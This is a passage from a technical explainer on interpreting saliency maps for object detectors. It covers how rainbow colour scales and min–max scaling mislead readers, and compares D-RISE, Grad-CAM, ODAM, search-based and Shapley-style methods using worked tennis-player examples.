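The guide's figures may come from another version of the package with a different colour map. Its captions describe magenta as the most salient colour, which fits gist_rainbow and rules out jet, since jet has no magenta. Anyone with a map from the current code can check the colour bar that Captum draws under the picture. If the end marked 0 is red, then red means low saliency. The guide's conclusion about the tennis player would still hold, because it relies on the magenta pixels, but a user who followed the advice on a new photograph and counted the red areas as important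 would mistake low saliency for high.

The two ends of gist_rainbow are also easy to confuse. Crimson and pinkish magenta both have maximum red and no green, so they differ only in blue, and blending with the photograph halves that difference. This resemblance may be why the guide mentions the two colours together.

### How people read rainbow scales

A reader who knows which end of the colour map is high still has to judge the colours in between. Reda points out in *Rainbow Colormaps* that people can't tell intuitively whether green comes before or after blue, and have to consult a legend. Lightness has a more natural order. Matplotlib's guidance recommends colour maps whose lightness increases steadily, and describes jet as a poor choice because its lightness varies widely.

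The same objection applies to gist_rainbow. Its lowest colour has a lightness of 53 and its highest 57, on the standard CIELAB scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Yellow, at 97, is the lightest of the main colours, and only cyan and green come close. In the four-cell example, the racket would therefore be the lightest area on the map, although its value is only a fifth of the upper body's. In a black-and-white printout, the upper body and the background would be almost the same grey.

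Experiments confirm that rainbow scales make some comparisons harder. In *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance*, Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues had climate scientists read maps in various colour scales. The scientists judged differences in magnitude significantly more accurately with scales that rose steadily in lightness, though these scales had no advantage for comparing spatial patterns. They still preferred the rainbow scale, and felt most confident and accurate with it. Someone reading a saliency map also judges a difference in magnitude when deciding how much less the racket mattered than the player, and the result suggests that feeling confident doesn't show they have read the colours well.

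Reda studied what people notice when they have no particular value to look up. In his first experiment, 70 online participants saw sets of six coloured fields and had to pick the one that "doesn't belong". Four came from the same statistical model, one had a different overall distribution of high and low values, and one differed only in some faint bean-shaped details. Reda had adjusted the two differences beforehand to be equally easy to spot with viridis, a scale that runs from dark purple to yellow with steadily rising lightness. Each participant did nine trials with each of four colour maps: jet, viridis, a blue-to-orange scale and shades of a single blue.

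With jet, participants overwhelmingly chose the field with the different overall distribution. With the single-hue blue scale, they were about equally likely to choose either field, but they were less sensitive to differences overall. Reda attributes this to people dividing a rainbow into named bands. By his measure, which groups neighbouring colours by the names people give them, jet has six distinct bands and the single-hue scale has two. The bands make high values easy to locate, but small variations within a band are hard to notice.

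Applied to the tennis player, the result would favour a rainbow for seeing that the strongest values lie on the person and a single hue for seeing whether the racket stands out slightly from its surroundings. The guide draws both conclusions from one rainbow picture. (Reda used artificial data with no photograph underneath and did not test gist_rainbow, so the size of the effect on saliency maps may be different.)

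The bands can also create boundaries where the data has none. In gist_rainbow, the gradual halo that large mask cells leave around a torso would break up into rings of blue, cyan, green and yellow. A viewer might mistake the edge of the green ring for the edge of the region the detector used.

The evidence that people mistake colour bands for real features is weaker than the warnings about it. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) also asked people to find the odd one out, this time among four fields. Colourful scales such as the rainbow helped, and the study found no evidence that the colour bands led people to see false features. Scales designed to look smooth also produce some bands, and viridis has four by Reda's measure.

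### The case for rainbow scales

Rainbow colour scales can work well when people need to read a specific value. In *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022), participants reading extreme values answered correctly 69% of the time with a rainbow scale, 10% with viridis and 71% with a scale designed for the experiment. The guide's readers have a similar task, since they are supposed to find the strongest colour. But the weather data covered an unusually large range of values, which is hard to represent with few distinct colours. A saliency map with values between 0 and 1 may not pose the same problem.

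*A Review and Collation of Graphical Perception Knowledge for Visualization Recommendation* (2021) describes how disagreement over rainbow colour maps depends on the task. Liu and Heer found the rainbow worst for putting colours in order and wanted to abandon it, but Reda and colleagues recommended it for reading values in data with fine spatial detail. In *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) object that avoiding rainbows has become a dogma. The uneven lightness of the classic versions can be avoided. They also suggest placing particular hues at key values, so that the scale works as a "color ruler". A saliency map could do this by giving one hue to the value that means "no effect", but min–max scaling prevents it because the position of that value on the colour scale changes from map to map.

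The arguments for rainbows apply less well to people with a colour-vision deficiency, who make up roughly 5% of the population. According to Matplotlib, the most common form makes it hard to distinguish red from green. In jet, green is in the middle of the scale and red is near the top, so people with this form may have trouble telling moderate values from high ones. In gist_rainbow, they may confuse low values with moderate ones.

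Reda screened his participants with a colour-vision test, so his results describe people with normal colour vision. In *A Crowdsourced Approach to Colormap Assessment*, Turton, Ware and colleagues (2017) looked at whether undetected colour-vision deficiencies distort experiments like these. They compared ordinary online workers with women, among whom deficiencies are rare, and with people known to have a deficiency. They concluded that the ordinary pool is acceptable for research. Even so, averages from such a pool are little help in choosing colours for someone who can't tell red from green.

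### What a readable map needs

Most of these problems have simple remedies, starting with the colour bar. Captum's bar shows the rescaled values, so it runs from 0 to 1 for every detection. A useful bar shows the values before rescaling, in meaningful units. One good choice is the average match score with a pixel visible minus the average with it hidden. In the four-cell example, this difference is 0.5 for the upper body and 0.1 for the racket, and it doesn't grow with the number of masks.

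Maps that will be compared should also share the same range. A match score lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two scores lies between −1 and 1. That full range can leave most maps very pale, so a narrower fixed range, such as −0.5 to 0.5, is often more practical. The colour bar in XAITK-Saliency's tutorial shows unscaled values, but the command meant to fix the range at −1 to 1 comes before the code draws the saliency map. The command therefore applies to the photograph underneath, and each map still stretches to its own lowest and highest values. The tutorial also describes bright areas as raising the detector's confidence and dark areas as lowering it, which doesn't work for jet because both ends of that colour map are dark.

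Finally, zero should have its own colour. Zennit is another toolkit for explaining neural networks, and its documentation, *Visualizing Results*, gives an example with values from −0.5 to 1 on a scale from blue through white to red. Min–max scaling puts zero a third of the way up the scale, where the colour is pale blue. This gives the "illusion of a shifted center" because the data looks mostly negative. Making the range symmetric around zero keeps zero in the middle of the scale, where the colour is white. The documentation recommends min–max scaling only where zero has no special meaning, but in a saliency map zero means that a pixel had no effect.

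Users of Microsoft's package can't get such a map by changing a setting. The function that combines the masks has a "normalize" option, but it only controls whether the function subtracts the average. The function scales the maps either way. A programmer would have to remove the two lines that do the scaling and convert the totals into differences. Captum would still rescale the result, so it would be better to draw the map directly in Matplotlib with fixed limits.

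On a blue–white–red scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the tennis player's upper body would be fully red, the legs light red and the racket pale pink. The background would be white, and the spectator's arm would be pale blue. If the detector had missed the player, even the upper body would be almost white.

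## Other methods that produce the same colours

D-RISE is one of several methods that give each pixel a number. Others also rescale their values to run from 0 to 1 and show them in rainbow colours, so their maps can look much like D-RISE maps even though the values measure different things. Depending on the method, red on a tennis player can mean that hiding the player makes the detector's output match the original detection less closely, that tiny changes to those pixels would alter the output, or that the network's internal features there are typical of people.

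The differences between these methods matter most in a photograph of several people. A map for the person on the left should show what influenced that detection, but some methods highlight whatever looks like a person anywhere in the picture.

### Gradients and small changes

A gradient map shows how much an output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Software can calculate this for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network from an output Y, such as the class score for "person". Each pixel x has three colour channels c, and the usual rule keeps the largest of the three gradients, ignoring the sign:

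M(x) = max_c |∂Y / ∂x_c|

A high value means making the pixel slightly brighter, darker or differently coloured would noticeably change the score. Because the value has no sign, a change that raises the score looks the same as one that lowers it.

Plain gradient maps are grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the n maps:

M_smooth(I) = (1 / n) × Σ M(I + noise)

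Gwon and Howell (2023), in *ODSmoothGrad*, apply SmoothGrad to two convolutional detectors, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, with 20 noisy copies of each image. Noise can move a box, so they match detections across copies only if their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.7.

Some methods calculate five maps for each detection, one for the class score and one for each edge of the box. This separates the effects that a D-RISE map combines. If a racket is red only in the map for the right-hand edge, the detector's placement of that edge is sensitive to the racket, but the class score is not.

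To check the edge maps, Gwon and Howell divided COCO's object outlines into thirds. A map for the left edge should overlap the left third more than the middle one, and they report substantial overlap with the expected thirds. They attribute some of the low results to inaccurate outlines and others to maps that highlighted features unrelated to the detected class. In the second case, it is unclear whether the detector was using those features.

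A gradient can't show what would happen if an object disappeared. Suppose a detector gives the tennis player a score of 0.9 as long as either the head or the torso is visible, and 0 if both are hidden. A visible racket adds 0.02. Slightly darkening either the head or the torso doesn't change the score, because the other is enough, so both have a gradient of 0. The racket's gradient is tiny but positive, so after min–max scaling the racket has the strongest colour on the map. Real networks respond more smoothly, but the same thing can happen to a lesser degree whenever a detector has more evidence than it needs.

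Studies disagree somewhat about whether gradient maps can single out one object. Petsiuk and colleagues found that plain gradient maps from YOLOv3 could not be used to explain a particular detection. Gwon and Howell show clearly different maps for two Labradors in the same photograph, but they used other detectors and smoothed the result, and either could account for the difference between the two findings. Their test with thirds doesn't measure how much of one dog's map falls on the other dog.

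### Why Grad-CAM highlights everyone

Grad-CAM works with the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, or channels, each responding to certain patterns. For a 480 by 640 pixel photograph, a late layer might have a grid of 15 by 20 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM enlarges its result from this grid to the size of the photograph, so the smooth edges of the coloured patches come from interpolation and don't indicate fine detail.

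Let A_ijk be the activation of channel k at grid position (i, j), and let the grid have Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels:

w_k = (1 / Z) × Σ_ij ∂Y / ∂A_ijk

H_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k × A_ijk)

A high value means that the position contains features that raise the score when averaged over the whole image. Averaging works for a classifier that only has to decide whether the image contains a person, but for a detector it discards the information about which person the score belongs to.

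A grid with four positions and a single channel shows how this happens. Two positions contain people, each with an activation of 4. The target detection's score depends only on the activation at the target's position, where the gradient is 0.8.

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target person | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Neighbour | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
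| Background, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average gradient, 0.2, so the neighbour gets the same value as the target, even though changing the neighbour's features would not affect the target's score.

The problem is especially clear on YOLOv3. The detector's last layer is itself a grid, and one of its channels holds the "person" scores for boxes of a given shape at every position. The target detection's score is a single number in that channel, so its gradient is 1 at that number and 0 everywhere else in the layer. When Grad-CAM averages the gradients in each channel, only this channel gets any weight. As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, Grad-CAM then displays the channel that contains the detection. The map therefore shows where the detector found people but doesn't explain why it found a particular one, such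 as the leftmost person.

Grad-CAM shares another limitation with all maps made from internal features. The features at one grid position summarise a much larger area of the photograph than the 32 by 32 pixels beneath them, so the features on a player's torso can include information from the racket. A map with red on the torso and blue on the racket shows where the useful features were stored in the network, but the pixels that produced them may lie elsewhere. D-RISE avoids this problem because it hides the pixels themselves.

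### One map per detection with ODAM

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, fix the averaging problem by keeping a separate weight for each position. Their method smooths the gradients of each channel slightly instead of averaging them over the whole image, and multiplies them by the activations position by position:

w_k = Φ(∂Y / ∂A_k)

H = max(0, Σ_k w_k ∘ A_k)

Here Φ is a Gaussian blur whose width depends on the size of the object, and ∘ means multiplication at each position. Without the blur, ODAM would produce the last column of the table, where the neighbour has a value of 0. The blur spreads some of the gradient to nearby positions. If it left 0.6 at the target and moved 0.2 to the neighbour, their values would be 2.4 and 0.8, and the neighbour would be a third of the way up the colour scale.

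A high ODAM value at a position means that the features there raised the output being explained. As with ODSmoothGrad, that output can be the class score or one edge of the box. Zhao and Chan found that class maps tend to concentrate on the centre of an object and edge maps on its outer parts. They also combine the class map and the four edge maps by taking the highest value at each position. In the combined map, red on a player's outstretched arm may come from any of the five outputs.

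ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE needed around three minutes per image with 5,000 masks on the same detector, FCOS. However, ODAM requires access to the network's internals and an existing detection to start from. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a gradient method can't explain an object the detector missed, such as the backpack in their example, because there is no output to work backwards from.

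One detector's map may not be typical of others. In Zhao and Chan's comparison, several detectors found the same person with high confidence, but their maps highlighted different regions, although the person's right arm was important to all of them.

### How well the maps separate neighbours

Zhao and Chan measure leakage onto other people by adding up the map's values inside all the labelled objects in an image and calculating what share lies inside objects other than the target. A perfectly separated map would score close to 0%. They used COCO and CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs averaging 22.6 people each. Boxes overlap in crowds, so the measure counts some of the target's own pixels as leakage. COCO also provides object outlines, which allow a stricter comparison.

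| Method | COCO, boxes | COCO, outlines | CrowdHuman, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 72.7% | 91.4% |
| D-RISE | 71.0% | 66.3% | 95.3% |
| ODAM | 34.8% | 19.5% | 56.9% |

ODAM separates objects much better than the other two, but even with outlines, about a fifth of the colour on objects in COCO images lies on the wrong ones.

D-RISE's poor result may come partly from a positive baseline in its maps. Irrelevant pixels have positive values until the mean is subtracted, and if it isn't, every other person in the crowd adds to the measured leakage. ODAM sets negative values to 0 and has no such baseline, so it has an advantage on this measure that doesn't come from explaining the detection better.

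Part of the leakage is real, however, because the match score can switch to a neighbour's box when the target is hidden. Zhao and Chan add that CrowdHuman has only one class, so the class probabilities in the match score barely help distinguish the candidates. In a photograph of a crowd, D-RISE therefore matches boxes almost entirely by their overlap.

In a user study on CrowdHuman, people tried to tell from the maps which person the detector had found. They were right 94.0% of the time with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM. So a reader of a D-RISE map of a crowd would often pick the wrong person if the image didn't show the target's box.

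Zhao and Chan also trained detectors to produce better-separated maps. Their Odam-Train procedure penalises the detector when maps for different objects look alike and when maps for detections of the same object look different. On CrowdHuman, this reduced leakage from 56.9% to 51.3%. However, the procedure changes the detector itself, and Zhao and Chan acknowledge a trade-off, because keeping the map strictly on one object means not using context. A map with no colour on the neighbours could therefore come from a detector trained to ignore them.

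The separated maps help when two people are hugging and non-maximum suppression may delete one of their boxes. Zhao and Chan keep both boxes if they overlap heavily but their maps have a correlation of 0.2 or less. They also delete a box that overlaps only slightly with another if the correlation is above 0.8. Together with the special training, these rules raised the share of people that FCOS found on CrowdHuman from 93.2% to 95.5%, so the maps evidently contained some information about which person each box belonged to.

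### Maps without a target

Eigen-CAM doesn't use gradients or a target detection. It takes the activations of one layer and finds the single pattern across channels that accounts for the most variation in them. If A is a table with one row per position and one column per channel, the method applies a singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, and multiplies the table by the first column of V:

H = A × v₁

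A high value means that the features at this position follow the strongest pattern in the layer, which may have nothing to do with a particular person.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds to people and one that responds to cars. Two people each have an activation of 2 in the first channel, and a car has an activation of 3 in the second. The strongest pattern is the one with the largest sum of squares, which is 2² + 2² = 8 for the people and 3² = 9 for the car. The map is therefore red on the car and blue on both people. If the car's activation were 2.5, its square would be 6.25, which is less than 8, and the colours would swap.

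Neither version of Eigen-CAM depends on which box the user clicked, so each gives the same map for the player, the racket and a spectator, and would give that map even for a detection the network never made. The map can show which areas produced strong features, which may help check whether a layer responds to the main objects at all. But red on the person doesn't support a claim that the map explains the "person" detection.

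### Searching for enough of the image

Another group of methods looks for a small set of regions from which the detector can recover the detection. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* divides the photograph into 100 irregular regions of similar colour. It then ranks them by adding one region at a time to a set S, choosing whichever raises the following score the most:

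F(S) = clue(S) + 1 − clue(V \ S)

V is the set of all regions, and V \ S is everything outside S. The clue score of a set is the highest product of IoU and class confidence among the candidate boxes when only that set is visible. F is therefore high if the detector can find the object from S alone but not from the rest of the image.

The box and class usually come from the dataset's label instead of the detector's output. A detection counts as correct with an IoU just above 0.5, so the map may explain a box that differs a lot from the one the detector predicted.

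The colours come from the order in which the search adds the regions. The first region gets a value of 0, and each later one gets the value of its predecessor minus the size of the change in F:

A_i = A_(i−1) − |F(S_i) − F(S_(i−1))|

Min–max scaling then puts the first region at 1. As long as F never falls, a region's colour shows how much of the score was still missing after the search added it, not how much the region itself contributed.

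The results can be very different, as they are for the detector that needs only a head or a torso. Each column of the table contains scaled values for the same detector and photograph.

| Cell | Gradient | D-RISE | Visual Precision Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Torso | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Racket | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D-RISE gives the head and the torso equal values because some of its masks hide both. The search has to add one before the other. Once the head is in the set, adding the torso brings the score almost to its full value. Almost nothing is then missing, so the torso gets nearly the bottom colour. If the search had started with the torso, the colours would be reversed.

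The racket contributes a little but gets the same value as the background. This always happens to the last region that adds anything, because nothing is missing after it. With 100 regions, the last contribution is usually small, but a low value on a racket in one of these maps is still poor evidence that the racket contributed nothing.

Search methods can also reveal regions that hinder the detector. *Visual Precision Search* examined objects in COCO that the detector Grounding DINO had missed, using the label as the target. For 41% of these objects, the search found a limited part of the image in which the detector could detect the object, compared with 27% for regions chosen by D-RISE. In those cases, the surroundings had helped to prevent a detection. For objects that the detector had located but misclassified, the figures were 70% and 50%.

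### PhaseWin and the case for greedy search

Adding one region at a time is a greedy strategy because it never reconsiders an earlier choice. *Visual Precision Search* justifies it with a theorem about diminishing returns. If a region adds less to the score when more regions are already in the set, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute in *PhaseWin* that the theorem applies. Under the formula for F, the scores of S and of everything outside S always add up to 2, so a region adds exactly as much when it comes first as when it comes last. If a region's contribution could only shrink as more regions are added, it would therefore have to stay constant. The theorem thus covers only the case in which every region contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is visible.

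The assumption fails even for a detector that needs only one of three parts. Suppose the head, the torso or the legs alone gives a score of 0.9. Adding the head raises F by 0.9, because the detector finds the player. Adding the torso then changes nothing, because the legs are still outside the set and would be enough on their own. Adding the legs raises F by another 0.9, because nothing left outside the set can produce the detection. After the head, then, adding the torso raises F no more than adding a patch of empty background. If the search picks the background next, F doesn't change, and the background gets the same top colour as the head. Exact ties will be rare in real photographs, but small accidental differences can decide the order in the same way.

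Gu and colleagues still use greedy search's ranking as the standard to match, and do not conclude that the search works badly. They offer a guarantee under different assumptions, roughly that regions form groups and that most of the gain comes from the first region in each group. The head, torso and legs in the example would violate these assumptions, since the last of them adds as much as the first.

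PhaseWin is mainly meant to make the search faster. With 100 regions, a greedy search tests 100 candidates, then 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Each test takes two runs of the detector, one for the set and one for the rest of the image, so each detection takes 10,100 runs. PhaseWin scores all the remaining regions once, accepts the best one, and keeps a list of those that scored reasonably close to it. It then rescores only the top of that list before starting a new round. On COCO with Grounding DINO, this took 2,853 runs on average, but the score on a test that reveals regions in order of importance was 6% lower. With 50 regions, it took 537 runs.

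A more basic limitation is that even in a perfect greedy ranking, the first ten regions may not be the best set of ten, as Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. A method that adds one region at a time can miss two regions that are useful only together. The paper's alternative method tries many sets of a fixed size and gradually favours the regions that recur in the best ones. The researchers tested it on image classifiers and on language models that accept images, but not on detectors.

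### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Most of the methods above were developed when detectors were convolutional networks with a fixed list of classes. In a transformer, attention layers let each position in the image use information from every other position, which makes it harder to infer from a feature's location which pixels mattered. Zhao and Chan applied ODAM to DETR, an early transformer detector, but took the features from its convolutional part, before the transformer.

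Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO take a text prompt as well as an image and return boxes for whatever the text describes. Grounding DINO combines the text and image at several stages. *Visual Precision Search* found that gradient methods did poorly on this detector, and attributes this to the gradient reflecting both text and image, which makes it a less reliable guide to the image alone. On tests that reveal pixels in order of importance, D-RISE beat ODAM on Grounding DINO, whereas Zhao and Chan had found the opposite on FCOS, a convolutional detector. A method's performance on one kind of detector is therefore weak evidence about its maps for another.

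Florence-2 outputs its answer, including the box coordinates, as text, with no confidence scores. The search can still run, but it can use only the IoU. A red patch on a person then means that the region helped to put the box in the right place. It doesn't show how confident the model was that the box contained a person. The 2025 and 2026 papers often print maps for Grounding DINO and Florence-2 in the same style, although the colours stand for different scores.

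PhaseWin also saves less time on Florence-2. It needed 2,184 runs per detection on COCO with 50 regions, compared with about 2,550 for a full greedy search, according to an earlier paper on the method, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025).

With these models, a user can single out one person by description, such as "the woman on the left". The other people in the photograph may then be a legitimate part of the explanation, because "on the left" describes a position relative to something else. Zhao and Chan's measure would count any colour on a neighbour as leakage, even though it could be correct for such a prompt.

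### Building the explanation into the detector

All of these methods examine a detector that somebody else has already trained. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, instead change the detector so that it produces a map as part of its normal work. For each class, the network learns a prototype, a list of numbers that represents the typical features of that class. At every position in the image, it compares the local features z with the prototype p and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

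S = σ(z · p + b)

Here b is a constant learned for each class, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The detector uses these scores to choose the class. To produce the map for "person", it enlarges the "person" scores from several layers to the size of the photograph, averages them and applies min–max scaling.

A high value therefore means that the features at this position match the pattern the detector has learned for a person. Unlike a gradient or a masking experiment, the map consists of numbers that the detector used in its decision. PIEDet was also more accurate than YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on a collection of photographs taken in low light, with an average precision of 69.1% compared with 64.4%. Producing the maps took 1,314 seconds, compared with 38,769 seconds for D-RISE.

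The map is directly linked to the decision about the class, but not to the box, which a separate branch of the network calculates. Training rewards high "person" scores inside the labelled boxes of people and high background scores outside them, so one would expect the colour to lie on people even if the features there use information from a nearby racket or pair of skis.

PIEDet makes one map per class rather than one per detection, so everyone in a group photograph shares the same map. This map is much like the one Grad-CAM produces on YOLOv3, where the colours also show the "person" score at each position. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and evaluate each map against all the correctly detected objects of its class together. Their map can explain why the detector found people in the photograph, but explaining the detection of one particular person requires a method that starts from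 that person's box.

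## What high saliency on the person shows

When the strongest colour on a D-RISE map lies on a tennis player, people may take it as support for any of four claims:

- Hiding these pixels tends to make the match worse.
- The pixels are necessary, so the detector would lose the player without them, even with the rest of the photograph visible.
- The pixels are sufficient, so the detector would find the player with nothing else visible.
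- The detector recognises a person in much the same way as people do.

Only the claim about the match follows directly from a D-RISE value, and only if there are enough masks and the cells are small enough. The value is an average over random masks, whereas necessity depends on a single image, the photograph with only those pixels missing, and sufficiency depends on another, the photograph with only those pixels present.

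Random masks almost never produce either image. On a 16 by 16 grid, the upper half of the standing person from the earlier examples touches at least 12 cells. A mask has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hiding all 12, so a run of 5,000 masks will hide the whole upper body about once at most. The map therefore mostly shows what happens when parts of the upper body are hidden along with about half of the rest of the image.

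### Two detectors with the same map

More masks would not close the gap. Two detectors could both depend only on the player's upper body and the racket, but one finds the player if either region is visible, and the other only if both are. The match score is 1 if the detector finds the player and 0 if it doesn't.

| Upper body | Racket | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 1 | 1 |
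| Visible | Hidden | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | Visible | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0 | 0 |

If each region is visible half the time, the four rows are equally likely. The "either" detector's average score rises from 0.75 to 1 when the upper body is visible, a difference of 0.25. The "both" detector's average rises from 0.25 to 0.5, also a difference of 0.25. The racket gets the same values as the upper body, so the two detectors have identical maps.

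Although their maps show the same colours, the two detectors depend on the upper body in different ways. For the "either" detector, the upper body is sufficient but not necessary, because the racket alone would also be enough. For the "both" detector, the upper body is necessary but not sufficient, because the racket is required too. Without the racket, the "either" detector would still find the player, but the "both" detector would not.

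The example generalizes to any detector. If a detector has match score f(S) when the set of regions S is visible, we can define a second detector whose score is 1 − f(everything outside S). Any set of regions that is sufficient for one detector is necessary for the other. With p = 0.5, a set of regions is as likely to be hidden as shown, so the two detectors always have the same D-RISE map.

Changing p makes the results for the two detectors differ. If each region is visible 85% of the time, the upper body seldom affects the "either" detector's score, because the racket is usually visible too. The average score is only 0.15 higher with the upper body visible than with it hidden. For the "both" detector, the difference is 0.85. But min–max scaling would still give both regions the top colour on both maps, so a user would have to look at the unscaled values to tell the detectors apart.

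Testing the two claims directly is simpler and takes two more runs of the detector. Hiding the whole upper body in the original photograph tests whether it is necessary for the detection, and hiding everything else tests whether it is sufficient. However, a photograph with a large black patch is an unusual input for the detector.

### Real networks of both kinds

Real networks tend towards one behaviour or the other. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied image classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 patches, blurred most of them, and searched for the smallest sets of sharp patches that kept the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level.

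They found several such sets for a typical photograph. ResNet50, an older convolutional network, averaged 6.8 sets of about 7 patches each, and LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, averaged 12.6 sets of 5.5 patches each. A patch that belongs to one set but not another is usually unnecessary, because the other set is sufficient for the network.

Jiang and colleagues call a network "disjunctive" if it can use any of several small sets of patches, like the "either" detector. They call it "compositional" if it builds its confidence from many parts together. This is a softer version of the "both" detector, because removing a part lowers the confidence but doesn't eliminate it. To measure this, they removed patches from the sufficient sets and counted the subsets that kept at least half the original confidence. Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300 such subsets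 per photograph, and ResNet50 had about 300. They were surprised to find that the type of normalisation (the way a network rescales its internal values) mattered more than whether the network was convolutional or a transformer.

So the same red patch on a person could easily mean different things for two networks of similar accuracy. However, these networks were classifiers, and a detector built on one of them may not behave the same way.

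### Measuring parts together

Some methods use the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's reward among its players. The players are regions of the image, and each gets the average amount it adds to the score over all possible orders of revealing the regions. *BSED* (2023) applies this to object detectors. Each extra region doubles the number of runs needed for an exact calculation, so in practice the value has to be estimated.

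The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish the two imaginary detectors. The first region added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing with the "either" detector, while the reverse is true with the "both" detector. Averaged over the two orders, each region gets 0.5 in both cases.

What does separate them is the interaction between two regions i and j, meaning what they add together beyond what they add alone:

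I = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅)

Here f(∅) is the score with nothing visible. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" detector and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the "both" detector. A negative number means the regions can replace each other, and a positive number means the detector requires both.

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) explains image classifiers using interactions between pairs of pixels. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) extend the idea to detectors and larger groups in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*. Their method, VX-CODE, divides the photograph into patches and runs two searches using D-RISE's match score without the objectness factor. One starts from an empty image and adds the patches that raise the score the most, which roughly identifies the patches sufficient for the detection. The other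 starts from the full photograph and removes the patches whose removal lowers the score the most, which is closer to identifying the necessary patches.

The first patch in each search gets a value of 1. When adding, each later patch gets the amount by which the score still fell short of 1 before its turn. When removing, it gets the score that was still left. If the searches handle two patches at a time, the imaginary detectors now have different maps:

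| Detector | Region | Map from adding | Map from removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | Upper body | 1 | 1 |
| "Either" | Racket | 0 | 1 |
| "Both" | Upper body | 1 | 1 |
| "Both" | Racket | 1 | 0 |

The choice between the upper body and the racket is arbitrary, so their values could be swapped wherever they differ. A reader needs both maps and has to know which is which, because the map made by adding for the "either" detector looks the same as the map made by removing for the "both" detector.

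The "both" detector requires searching regions in pairs, because neither region helps on its own. This search is slow, taking 768 seconds per detection with DETR, or 96 seconds with two shortcuts that barely changed the results.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the chosen patches work together by taking the five highest-ranked patches from each method and calculating the interaction of every pair. The average over 300 DETR detections was 0.051 for VX-CODE, 0.031 for D-RISE and 0.007 for Grad-CAM. The numbers are small partly because two patches in an otherwise empty image rarely produce a good match. The comparison also favours VX-CODE, since it picks patches for what they add to those already chosen.

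Combining the two questions in one score loses the distinction again. *Visual Precision Search* and *PhaseWin* use such a score, F, whose two terms Gu and colleagues describe as sufficiency and necessity. For the upper body alone, F is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with the "either" detector and 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 with the "both" detector, so telling the detectors apart requires reporting the two terms separately.

### Average maps for "person"

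A map of one tennis player also doesn't show whether the detector treats other people similarly. To look for general patterns, Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the D-RISE map of every detection in a class to the object and some of its surroundings, normalised the crops, resized them to the average size for the class, and averaged them.

For "person", the paper reports that the upper parts of bodies are more salient. For "giraffe", the colour spreads over the whole animal, and the average map shows the outlines of giraffes facing left and right. The paper supports the result for people with a picture and a short remark, but gives no number for how much more the upper body matters.

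Averaging maps across many images compensates for using too few masks on each one, because chance errors in the separate maps largely cancel out. According to their supplementary material, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks per image on 40,000 images for YOLOv3, and 2,000 masks per image on 5,000 images for Faster R-CNN. With a 30 by 30 grid, that is only about six masks per cell for YOLOv3 and two for Faster R-CNN.

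Averaging saliency maps across photographs can make some body parts look less important than they are, because not all parts line up equally well. A head is usually near the top of the box, while legs may be together, apart, folded under a table or outside the photograph. Suppose the head and one foot have a value of 1 in every map, but the foot is on the left in half of the photographs and on the right in the other half. The average is 1 for the head and 0.5 for each place where the foot might be, so the foot looks half as important as the head, although it matters just as much in every photograph. This could explain some of the emphasis on upper bodies.

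Normalising the maps before averaging them also gives a detection that barely changes under masking as much weight as one that depends heavily on a few pixels. And an average can hide a minority of detections that work differently. Petsiuk and colleagues looked for such groups by clustering the maps and found nothing anomalous in COCO.

### A bright head and dim legs

Suppose that the map for one person matches the average, with a bright head and dim legs. This could mean that the head is decisive and the legs add little. But the legs can also be dim because they are redundant, meaning that the detector needs some part of the lower body to be visible, but any part will do.

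Divide a person into a head and three lower parts: the hips, the left leg and the right leg. One detector has a match score of 0.7 for the head plus 0.1 for each lower part. Another has a score of 1 if the head and at least one lower part are visible, and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the values are:

| | "Head counts most" | "Head and any lower part" |
|---|---|---|
| Head, visible average minus overall mean | 0.35 | 0.4375 |
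| Each lower part, visible average minus overall mean | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Lower part after scaling (head = 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Match score with all lower parts hidden | 0.7 | 0 |

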